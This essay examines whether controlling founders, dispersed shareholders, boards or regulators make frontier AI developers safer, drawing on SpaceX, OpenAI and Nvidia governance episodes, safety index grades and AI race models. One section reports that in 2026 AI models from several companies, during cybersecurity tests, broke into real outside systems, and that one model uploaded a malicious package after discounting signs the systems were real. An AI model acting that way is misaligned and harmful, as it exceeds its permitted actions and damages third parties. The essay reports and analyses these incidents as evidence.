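SpaceX published its filing a week later with every provision the officials had objected to, according to Tully (2026), in *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, the 3% stake needed to sue would be worth $45 billion. Joseph Lucoski, a securities lawyer, told Tully that the stock exchanges would not accept such terms from a smaller company, but everyone wanted a part of this listing. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June.

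The officials had undermined their own threat by writing that SpaceX would almost certainly join the main stock indices and become an "unavoidable holding" in their portfolios. A company has little reason to make concessions to investors who say they will have to buy its shares anyway.

AkademikerPension, a Danish pension fund for academics, put SpaceX on its exclusion list because of the company's governance structure and price, according to Reuters' *Danish pension fund excludes SpaceX citing governance and valuation* (2026). Chief Investment Officer's *Danish Pension Fund Blacklists SpaceX* reports that the ban also covers the outside managers who invest the fund's money. But one fund's refusal to buy could hardly affect a sale of this size.

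None of the six demands concerned AI safety, although SpaceX already owned xAI. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX had failed to disclose the departure of most of xAI's co-founders. SOC, which owned no SpaceX stock, wanted to know whether xAI was still worth what SpaceX had paid. The departures might also interest someone worried about safety, but SOC didn't raise safety concerns.

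In its *Investor Brief* (2026), Open MIC, a nonprofit that organizes shareholder campaigns at technology companies, linked unequal voting rights to the harm that AI could do. It argued that social media companies had caused real harm because investors could not restrain their founders, and that AI was too important to leave to "founder kings". It urged investors to act before OpenAI and Anthropic went public, when investors would have the most leverage.

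Open MIC was right about the timing, and investors who cannot vote a founder out have less power to restrain him. But the votes at Microsoft and Amazon weaken the rest of its argument. Investors there already have the power that Open MIC wants for SpaceX investors, and they haven't used it to make AI safer. Equal votes would let investors object to a reckless founder, but nothing so far suggests that they would do so before an accident.

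### The retreat of American stewardship

American regulators have made it harder for investors to press companies on any issue. In February 2025, SEC staff warned that large investors who pressure managers, for example by tying their votes on directors to a demand, could lose the right to use a simple disclosure form meant for passive owners. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they worked out what they could still say.

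SEC staff used to tell companies whether they would object if a shareholder proposal was left off the ballot. They stopped in November 2025 and made the change permanent in August 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *SEC makes shareholder proposal no-action pause permanent* (2026). The change seems to have made it easier for Amazon to exclude proposals. Four of the 12 it tried to exclude in 2025 still went to a vote, but none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 did. Meta didn't try to exclude any in 2026, perhaps because its founder can defeat any proposal that goes to a vote.

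In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the federal rule that makes companies put shareholders' proposals on the ballot. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority, has strayed from its original purpose, and has held back the development of state law. Responding to earlier hints of such a change, investors said in a petition quoted by ESG Dive that proposals were one of the few ways for dispersed owners to hold managers to account.

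Without the federal rule, state law and each company's own documents would determine which shareholder proposals reach the ballot. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 whatever the SEC does (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide what goes into the company's documents.

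Proxy advisers are under pressure too. A presidential order in December 2025 targeted their role and asked the SEC to consider curbing environmental and social proposals, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*. Glass Lewis has said that in 2027 it will stop giving all its clients one standard set of recommendations. Many investors rely on these firms, and Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) finds that support for proposals differed sharply depending on what ISS, another proxy adviser, had recommended.

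Regulators are only part of the explanation, though. American shareholders voted on 627 proposals in the season that ended in June 2024, 391 the next year and 334 the year after, according to McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues' *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*. Most of that fall came before SEC staff stopped reviewing exclusions. The number of environmental and social proposals, which include most of those about AI, kept falling afterward. Investors had filed 275 by the end of June 2026, compared with 482 a year earlier (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, 2026).

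### Why the largest funds ask for so little

Index funds have few people to do this work. In 2019 the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst counted 45 stewardship staff at BlackRock, who covered more than 11,000 companies. If each worked 1,800 hours a year, that came to about seven hours a year per company. The team has grown since, but even 20 hours would not be enough to judge whether a frontier model is safe to release.

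These managers also vote cautiously. Vanguard's funds supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals at American companies in the 2024 season. If index managers cast a quarter of the votes at a company and oppose a proposal, it needs two-thirds of the remaining votes to pass. On that assumption, the 26% vote for Microsoft's human rights proposal would represent about 35% of the votes cast by other shareholders.

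Investors also stand to make a great deal of money from AI. A diversified fund may gain when one company delays a dangerous model, but an industry-wide delay would cost it more. Suppose AI-related companies make up a third of a fund's value, and a coordinated six-month delay lowers their share prices by 3%, so the fund loses 1% of its value. If a catastrophe would destroy a quarter of the fund's value, the delay benefits the fund financially only if it cuts the risk by at least four percentage points, compared with 0.13 points for the single-company delay in the earlier example.

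The numbers are invented. A coordinated delay should reduce the risk more than a delay by one company would, though perhaps not 30 times as much. A fund manager could therefore want Microsoft to be more careful than its rivals and still have a financial reason to oppose a rule that slowed them all down.

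## Whether boards can remove a founder who lacks a majority vote

Even if large investors never ask for the six-month delay, the directors of a company without a controlling founder can dismiss a reckless chief executive. Kahl (2026), in *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*, quotes the Delaware law that gives them this power, under which a company's business is "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors".

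Two boards have removed famous AI founders, OpenAI's in November 2023 and Nvidia's in November 2026. Both founders returned within two weeks.

### OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company that built and sold OpenAI's models. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors answered to no investor and chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, was one of six directors and had no direct stake in the company.

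On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who resigned the same day. The board gave almost no details, and Microsoft learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

Investors spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back. On Sunday night the board hired an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI group and said it would hire any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, signed it too.

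Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because the staff could continue the same work there. They also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The directors still had all their legal powers, but using them to keep Altman out might have left them running a company with hardly any staff.

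*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned after four days and that most of the four directors who had removed him left. The board won some concessions. Adam D'Angelo, one of the four, kept his seat, and Altman stayed off the board until the following March and accepted an independent investigation.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out that investigation for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the previous board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him but that his conduct had not required it.

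OpenAI never released the full report. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true. The directors may not have been worried about any particular model, but a board that cannot trust what its chief executive tells it will struggle to judge whether the next model is safe.

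### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia is a better test of dispersed ownership because it has ordinary shareholders with one vote per share. Huang, who co-founded the company 33 years ago, owned about 3.6% of it.

Jensen Huang's troubles began on October 29, 2026, when the *New York Times* linked him to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Some American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, and some of the chips had allegedly gone to China illegally. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Hanson writes in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* that no public evidence shows Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence.

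On November 8 Huang told employees in a message that he had had an affair. The board opened an investigation but said it had confidence in him. Three days later the *New York Times* reported another affair, with an executive who reported to him. The directors met that day to consider removing him, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), and accepted his resignation.

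Nvidia announced this the next morning without giving a reason. It made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and appointed Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, as its first chair. The shares fell as much as 16% in early trading.

On November 17 Huang publicly offered to come back. Hours later Jones told analysts that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". He said Huang had resigned after disclosing behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”* (Tian, Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2026) reports that Jones told employees the next day that the directors had also acted over a "lack of candor". The board was less united than Jones made it sound, since three directors still supported Huang, according to a Semafor report cited in *‘We’ve got this’: Nvidia moves on from Jensen Huang as revenue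 doubles* (Dina, 2026).

Pressure on the board grew over the following days. A petition for Huang's return, supported by Elon Musk and other technology executives, collected more than 180,000 signatures. Scribner (2026) adds in *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang* that the directors were struggling to find a successor, since some people doubted that Kress had enough technical skill. On Sunday, November 22, President Trump wrote that he hoped the board would rehire Huang. The directors voted unanimously to do so that evening.

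Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to the directors and "convinced them". Reports differ on whether he joined their meeting. Semafor reported that he dialed in, and *Incompetent or pragmatic?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump said so himself. But *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he said only that he was "represented" there. It also reports that Trump held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025. The White House says outside advisers manage his investments without direction from him.

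Nvidia said that discussions with Huang had satisfied the board about his candor, and that input from senior levels of the government had made it confident he posed no national security risk. Its own investigation was unfinished. The shares rose more than 30% that day, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value.

As at OpenAI, the founder returned under slightly more oversight than before. Jones remained chair, a new committee of independent directors oversees export controls, and Nvidia is looking for a chief compliance officer.

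| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's votes | None as a shareholder; one of six board seats | About 3.6%, and a board seat |
| Who could remove the founder | The nonprofit's directors | The directors, whom shareholders elect |
| Reason the board gave | Lack of candor | Personal conduct and lack of candor |
| Who pressed for the founder's return | Staff, Microsoft and other investors | President Trump, shareholders, staff and technology executives |
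| Time away | Four days | Eleven days |
| What happened to the directors | Most left | They stayed |

### Whether Nvidia's board failed

The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried thinks Nvidia's directors were right both to remove Huang and to bring him back. Fried (2026), in *Harvard Law professor*, argues that a chief executive's affairs would not justify destroying $1 trillion of shareholders' money. He infers that the directors removed Huang because they feared Washington would punish Nvidia if they kept him. Once the president assured them that Huang was no threat, they no longer had that reason and brought him back.

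The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, in which the directors gave in to pressure from the share price and the president. If Fried is right, the jump in the share price also overstates how much investors value Huang, because some of the $1 trillion would reflect relief that the government was not going to act against Nvidia. Even after the jump, the company was worth about $4 trillion, compared with nearly $6 trillion in October, so investors were evidently worried about more than who ran it.

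Patel (2026) takes the opposite view in *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job*. Patel runs SOC Investment Group, the adviser to union pension funds that complained about SpaceX's disclosures. She argues that a board should plan for losing its chief executive and restrain a headstrong one, and that Nvidia's board did neither. She thinks a 30% jump with no change in the company's prospects shows that investors were dazzled by Huang.

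Fried and Patel disagree mainly about what a board is for. Fried judges whether to remove a founder by the effect on shareholder value. By that standard, directors should keep even a founder who takes excessive risks with AI if the company's shareholders are better off with that founder, which they could be because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Hired chief executives have fared worse than founders. Tian points to Harry Stonecipher at Boeing in 2005, Mark Hurd at HP in 2010 and Steve Easterbrook at McDonald's in 2019, who all lost their jobs over relationships or attempts to conceal them. None was reinstated. These are three selected examples, but none of the men had founded the company he ran, and their boards could find someone else to run it.

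Boards and investors do sometimes remove founders permanently or for many years. Apple forced out Steve Jobs in 1985 and brought him back only in 1997. Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive in 2017 after several large investors demanded it, and never returned to the post. Even a majority of the votes may not protect a founder. Adam Neumann held a majority at the office company WeWork, but stepped down in 2019 after its attempt to go public failed and it urgently needed cash. Investors no longer believed he was good for the company, whereas many Nvidia investors thought Huang was the only suitable person to lead theirs.

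### Shareholders who vote for a dominant founder

Kate Jackson, who writes about corporate law, doubts that stronger shareholder rights would change much. In *What is the solution to corporate imperialism?* (Jackson, 2026), she argues that shareholders usually support dominant founders when given a vote on them, and her main example is Tesla.

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could give Musk new stock worth up to about $1 trillion if the company meets extremely ambitious targets. More than 75% of the votes were in favor. Musk was allowed to vote his own stake of about 15%, but even if he voted all of it for the plan, roughly two-thirds of the other votes were also in favor. Norway's oil fund voted against the plan, and both main proxy advisers had recommended rejecting it.

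The vote was partly about control of AI. Musk had said he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" at Tesla without strong influence over the company, and he wanted about a quarter of the votes. He had also said he should not have so much control that nobody could throw him out if he went crazy. At SpaceX, nobody else can remove him. Tesla's chair warned before the vote that Musk might leave if the plan failed. Shareholders who disliked the plan therefore had to weigh it against losing him, a choice much like the one Nvidia's directors faced.

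Jackson also cites the rise in Nvidia's shares and the demand for Anthropic's, whose buyers have little say over its board. These are weaker examples, because people buy a stock when they expect to make money, whatever they think of how the company is run. Outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet have voted heavily for equal voting rights, which is evidence against the idea that they like dominant founders in general. Investors seem to want the power to remove a founder but have little wish to use it while the founder is making them money.

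Jackson's suggestions include giving some institutional investors more power relative to small shareholders, who may be more easily swayed by hype. That might have changed the result at Tesla. It would probably do less about catastrophic risk, which institutional investors have hardly raised with AI companies. She doesn't expect much from the courts either, and quotes the law professor Ann Lipton, who sees no chance that a Delaware court would fault Nvidia's directors for relying on the president's word.

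### Dismissing a founder over AI risk

Neither Altman nor Huang lost his job over a dangerous model. A board that tried to dismiss a founder for refusing the six months could face similar resistance and would need a strong reason to go through with it.

In the example of the $40 billion delay, the company was worth $1.5 trillion. Suppose its founder refuses to wait, and the directors hire somebody who will. If the share price falls by 16%, as Nvidia's briefly did, shareholders lose $240 billion on top of the cost of the delay. For an investor who owns 1% of every listed company, the delay now has to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.9 percentage points, instead of 0.13, to be worth the money. For someone who owns only this company, it has to cut the risk by about 19 points. (This treats the fall in the share price as permanent, which it might not be.)

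The diversified investor could lose even more if the founder's departure hurt other companies. Peck (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, reports that Huang's exit sent the whole stock market into a correction, usually a fall of at least 10% from a recent high. AI stocks had already been weak, so his exit was probably not the only cause. Still, owning shares across the market may make an investor less willing to see a star founder go.

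The directors would also have to explain their decision. At Nvidia, most of the allegations were already in the newspapers, but in a dispute about AI risk, the evidence might be confidential test results that few outsiders could interpret. OpenAI's directors said very little and lost nearly all their staff's support within a weekend. A rival could also hire the founder and most of the researchers, as Microsoft offered to do.

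Better preparation would help. Nvidia's board had no succession plan, according to Linda Ford, a governance expert whom Kahn interviewed, and WilmerHale found that OpenAI's directors had acted hastily and without warning important people. A board with a respected successor and a clear public explanation might have held out in either case.

Directors could also overrule a founder without firing anyone. Stokel-Walker notes that under an agreement OpenAI made with California's attorney general in October 2025, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Staff have less reason to revolt over a delayed release than over a dismissed leader, although a founder considered indispensable could still threaten to resign.

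Being indispensable can protect a careful founder too. Huang or Altman could probably grant a six-month delay and keep his job, even though neither has special shares. But that protection lasts only while staff and investors expect the founder to make them rich, and a founder who kept giving up revenue for safety would gradually lose it. Zuckerberg would keep his 60.8% of the votes however much his caution cost.

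## Safety practices compared across ownership structures

Zuckerberg and Musk are freer than other AI leaders to put caution ahead of the share price, but their companies get worse safety grades than their main American rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave Meta a D+ and xAI an F. It gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and Anthropic a C+, the highest grade.

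### Seven reviewers and 37 indicators

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gathers the evidence, and seven outside experts grade the companies. The experts include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford. The July edition uses evidence up to June 3, 2026: company documents, test results, press reports and a voluntary survey of the companies. xAI didn't answer the survey, for the first time since the index began.

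The index has 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Reviewers grade each company on the domains they know best and decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the grades on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is zero. Some reviewers are outspoken critics of the industry, which may make the grades harsh, but harsh grading wouldn't obviously favor one kind of ownership.

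The table also includes scores from two earlier editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July and December 2025.

| Company | Who controlled it at the time | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No controlling founder; a trust chose part of the board, and later most of it | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
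| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, if they voted together | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Musk | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

In July 2026, the three companies with controlling founders averaged 1.33 on the institute's index, while Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 2.47. Anthropic's founders gained their majority only in November 2026, so its scores are not evidence for founder control. Dispersed investors controlled neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, and the institute doesn't grade Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia. The index therefore compares controlling founders with a trust and a nonprofit rather than with dispersed investors.

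Meta's safety practices improved and xAI's worsened while each company kept the same controlling founder, so something other than ownership must explain the changes. Meta published a fuller safety framework. Reviewers criticized xAI for Grok's sexualized images, and the July 2026 edition added an indicator for such incidents.

xAI's governance grade also fell from a C- in July 2025 to an F a year later. One of the four governance indicators is a company's legal structure, and in July 2025 nobody had yet reported that xAI was no longer a benefit corporation. The reviewers may therefore have given it credit for a commitment it had already dropped. Leaving out the governance domain altogether doesn't change the order of the five companies in 2026, though.

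The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that they did so before governments had put a durable alternative in place. These promises were the closest thing the companies had to a written commitment to the six-month delay, and neither founder control nor a trust nor a nonprofit protected them.

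### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia in a second assessment

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, do include companies with dispersed investors. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, and they graded only the written frameworks in which 12 companies say how they will handle catastrophic risk. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that "will" do something scores higher than one that "may consider" it. Here are the scores for eight of the companies, in percent and in the order of the names at the top:

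| | Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Anthropic, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 21, 20, 16 | 18, 18, 16 | 34, 33 |
| Identifying risks | 23, 22, 22 | 7, 11, 14 | 26, 32 |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | 27, 21, 21 | 13, 16, 11 | 21, 28 |
| Reducing risks | 20, 27, 5 | 28, 23, 14 | 41, 38 |
| Governance | 15, 12, 16 | 25, 21, 23 | 49, 35 |

The companies with controlling founders averaged 19% overall and those with dispersed investors averaged 17%, which is hardly a difference. But all three founder-controlled companies did better at identifying risks and deciding how much risk is acceptable, while all three companies with dispersed investors did better on governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them.

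The governance scores are consistent with the concern that nobody can correct a controlling founder. The July index found similar gaps. Its reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and they noted that Meta's framework gave its board no power over releases. But they criticized OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its safety advisers, so founder control isn't the only possible cause. Frontier AI is not the main business of Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, which might explain why they have thought less about what a frontier model could do.

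The two assessments are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence in one of its six domains. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, before the company relaxed its promise to pause.

Both assessments depend heavily on what companies publish. Two companies with equally safe models and identical tests would get different grades if only one published its results. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured disclosure directly, using 100 indicators. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36, despite their different owners. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want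 to avoid very low rankings but have little reason to aim for high ones.

### AI models that broke into real systems in 2026

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta entered real outside computer systems. These events are a useful check on the grades because they concern what models did rather than what companies wrote. The best-documented incidents became public after June 3, too late to be included in the July index.

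Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9, all during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, says the company had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic blamed the models as well as the mistake, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. British government testers reported a separate incident involving Claude.

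Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to CNN. In September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and Google confirmed this.

OpenAI and Anthropic had no controlling founder at the time, so this kind of failure can happen without one. But none of the four companies answered mainly to dispersed investors, so the incidents can't show whether such investors would have prevented them.

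The number of incidents is a poor measure of carelessness. If one company finds four break-ins in 400 tests and another finds one in 50, the second has fewer incidents but twice the rate. These numbers are invented, and no comparable count of tests is public. Anthropic may have disclosed more incidents partly because it searched its records more thoroughly.

### Lévesque's case that money wins everywhere

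The law professor Maroussia Lévesque thinks these differences in structure matter little. Her study for the AI Now Institute, *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), compares Google, an ordinary for-profit company, with OpenAI and Anthropic. All three say they want to benefit humanity, but she concludes that they all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest."

One of her main arguments is that AI costs so much to develop that every developer needs investors, regardless of its charter. She cites Anthropic's operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That loss is less than 4% of revenue, and Anthropic had enough cash to afford a delay, so its huge commitments to buy computing power are better evidence for her argument. In *Coming Soon*, the announcement of the study, she also predicts that stock listings will weaken the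 companies' incentives to put their missions first but give activist shareholders new ways to apply pressure.

Needing money puts a company under pressure, but the company may not always give in. The weakened promises to pause support Lévesque's conclusion. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms count against it, unless both were good for business. If every precaution that later helps a company counts as financial interest, almost nothing could prove her wrong. A fairer test would list decisions in which safety and profit seemed to conflict at the time, and count how often the company chose each.

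Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, notes that OpenAI's directors are legally required to consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. This obligation would rule out the outcome Lévesque describes if the directors followed it strictly, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do.

*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests that AI companies may have focused on the wrong threat by weakening shareholders, because others in the American technology industry may endanger their missions more. The revolt by OpenAI's staff in 2023 fits this idea. If the idea is right, neither a founder's votes nor stronger shareholder rights would protect a safety mission very well.

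Lévesque doesn't compare Meta or xAI, so her study can't show whether one person with secure control behaves differently.

### Whether founder control widens the spread

A more moderate claim is that founder control makes companies differ more from one another without making them safer on average. Sonnenfeld and Tian describe a similar pattern in financial results, a "barbell" of great successes and disasters.

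Safety spending would probably vary more among companies where a founder decides alone than among those where a board decides, because averaging several directors' views moderates extreme ones. Suppose that the people who lead AI companies would on average spend 10% of the research budget on safety, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. If a founder decides alone at each company, the standard deviation across companies is also four points. If five directors with independent views settle on their average, companies still spend 10% on average, but the standard deviation falls to 4/√5, or about 1.8 points. If the directors' views have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to about 3.1 points. The wider spread among founder-controlled companies is more dangerous if a single careless company can cause a catastrophe.

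The index initially appears to fit this claim very well. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the average score of the three companies with controlling founders barely changed, from 1.35 to 1.33, but the gap between their highest and lowest scores grew from 0.70 to 1.36. Over the same period, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI shrank from 0.54 to 0.38.

But the growth came mostly from a sharp drop in xAI's score, and the result depends on how one classifies Google, which its two founders control only when they agree. If Google counts as a company without a controlling founder, the gap between the best and worst scores in July 2026 is 0.67 for the founder-controlled companies (Meta and xAI) and 0.65 for the other three. The two groups then have almost the same spread, though the founder-controlled companies still have the lower average.

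Even with Google counted as founder-controlled, three companies will usually have a wider range than two. Of the ten ways to pick three of these five companies, six give the three a wider range than the remaining two, and in five the difference is at least as large as the real one. The real difference is therefore almost no evidence that ownership affects the range.

SaferAI's overall scores allow a fairer comparison, with three companies in each group. The scores span five percentage points among companies with controlling founders and two among those with dispersed investors. Of the 20 ways to divide the six scores between the two groups, three produce a difference in range at least this large in the same direction, which is weak evidence that scores vary more among founder-controlled companies. Those companies also have a slightly higher average score.

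More data of the same kind would not help much, because there are too few frontier developers. If founder control doubled the standard deviation of safety scores, researchers would need nearly 20 companies with each ownership structure to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

### Separating founders' beliefs from their votes

A larger sample would still not separate the effect of ownership from the effect of founders' beliefs. Anthropic's founders started the company because they feared AI, and they also set up its trust. Its high grades could come from the trust, from the founders' beliefs, or from the employees those beliefs attracted. Musk also fears AI, and his company, xAI, has the lowest score of the five, so fear alone evidently isn't enough to earn high grades. But that comparison can't show what xAI would do if Musk's beliefs stayed the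 same and a board could fire him.

The best comparison would follow the same founders before and after they gained control. Anthropic's next grade will soon allow this comparison, because its founders did not yet have their majority when the reviewers graded it in July. But they gained that majority as the company went public, so a lower grade could result from the founders' new power, pressure from new shareholders, or neither.

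## Whether founder control relieves the pressure to race

A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore the stock market but still faces race pressure, the temptation to be less cautious because a rival may get ahead. A six-month delay gives competitors six more months to advance, whoever controls the company. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic raced one another for years as private companies with no quarterly results to report. Companies with very different owners may therefore take similar precautions, because they all face the same rivals.

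### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

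A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward the rival. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, and all of them have chosen the same *s*. One team considers cutting its safety by a small amount *ε*:

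1. The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*.
2. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gains *e*. The cut therefore brings an expected gain of *εse*/*µ*.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.
4. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

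*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With five companies, *µ* = 2 and *e* = 0.8, each company chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Three companies instead of five | 17% |
| Enmity of 1 | 60% |
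| Enmity of 0.5 | 20% |
| Capability matters half as much (*µ* = 1) | 75% |
| Each company knows its own capability | 60% |
| Each company knows everyone's capability | 60% |

A founder's majority doesn't change what companies know about one another or how much capability matters, which depends on the technology. It also doesn't reduce the number of rivals. Armstrong and colleagues think the best way to do that is to encourage teams to merge, but a founder with a majority can refuse any merger.

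Enmity, by contrast, depends on who controls the company. It equals what that person loses if a rival wins, divided by what they lose in a disaster. Suppose a founder's stake will be worth $400 billion if the company wins, $80 billion if a rival does, and nothing after a disaster. The founder's enmity is 320/400, or 0.8. An investor with equal stakes in all five companies loses nothing when a rival wins, so their enmity is zero. But that investor doesn't choose the safety level, and a hired chief executive whose wealth is in the company's stock has the same financial enmity as the founder.

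A founder's beliefs can change their enmity a lot. If the founder would also pay $240 billion to spare strangers a disaster, enmity falls to 320/640, or 0.5. If all five companies' leaders felt that way, the chance of disaster would be 20%. But a founder who thinks, as Elon Musk may, that a rival's AI would be almost as bad as a disaster has an enmity close to 1.

### What one careful founder achieves

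Now suppose that one of the five founders takes every precaution, whatever it costs. If the other four don't react, the careful company wins about 5% of the time instead of 20%, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 48%. If the other four readjust, they raise their own safety level to about 0.6, because they have one less serious competitor. The chance of disaster then falls to about 38%. (The paper treats all teams alike, so these figures are our extension of its model.)

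This counts in favor of founder control, because a hired chief executive who cut the company's chance of winning by three-quarters would probably lose the job before rivals had time to slow down.

However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model in which one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for every company. Three companies start with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three keep to a common limit on the share of computing power used to make models more capable, the race takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4%. If only one company keeps to the limit, its rivals also slow down, but less than they would under the common limit.

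Gan also separates impatience from rivalry. At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by 0.083. If companies were merely impatient and ignored the harm they did to others, they would accept that delay for a reduction of only 0.0075, so rivalry must explain most of the companies' unwillingness to wait. A founder's votes can protect a patient plan from impatient investors, but in this model even a perfectly patient founder would race almost as fast as an impatient one.

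These numbers are illustrative. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed how fast companies race, then calculated how strong the contest between them must be to explain that speed. If the risk is 25% instead, rivalry matters less but still accounts for much of the danger.

There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices depended on their attitude to risk, but also on early momentum, what their opponent did and fear of falling behind. Volunteers in a game have much less at stake than founders, but the result suggests that a cautious founder may not stay cautious in a close race.

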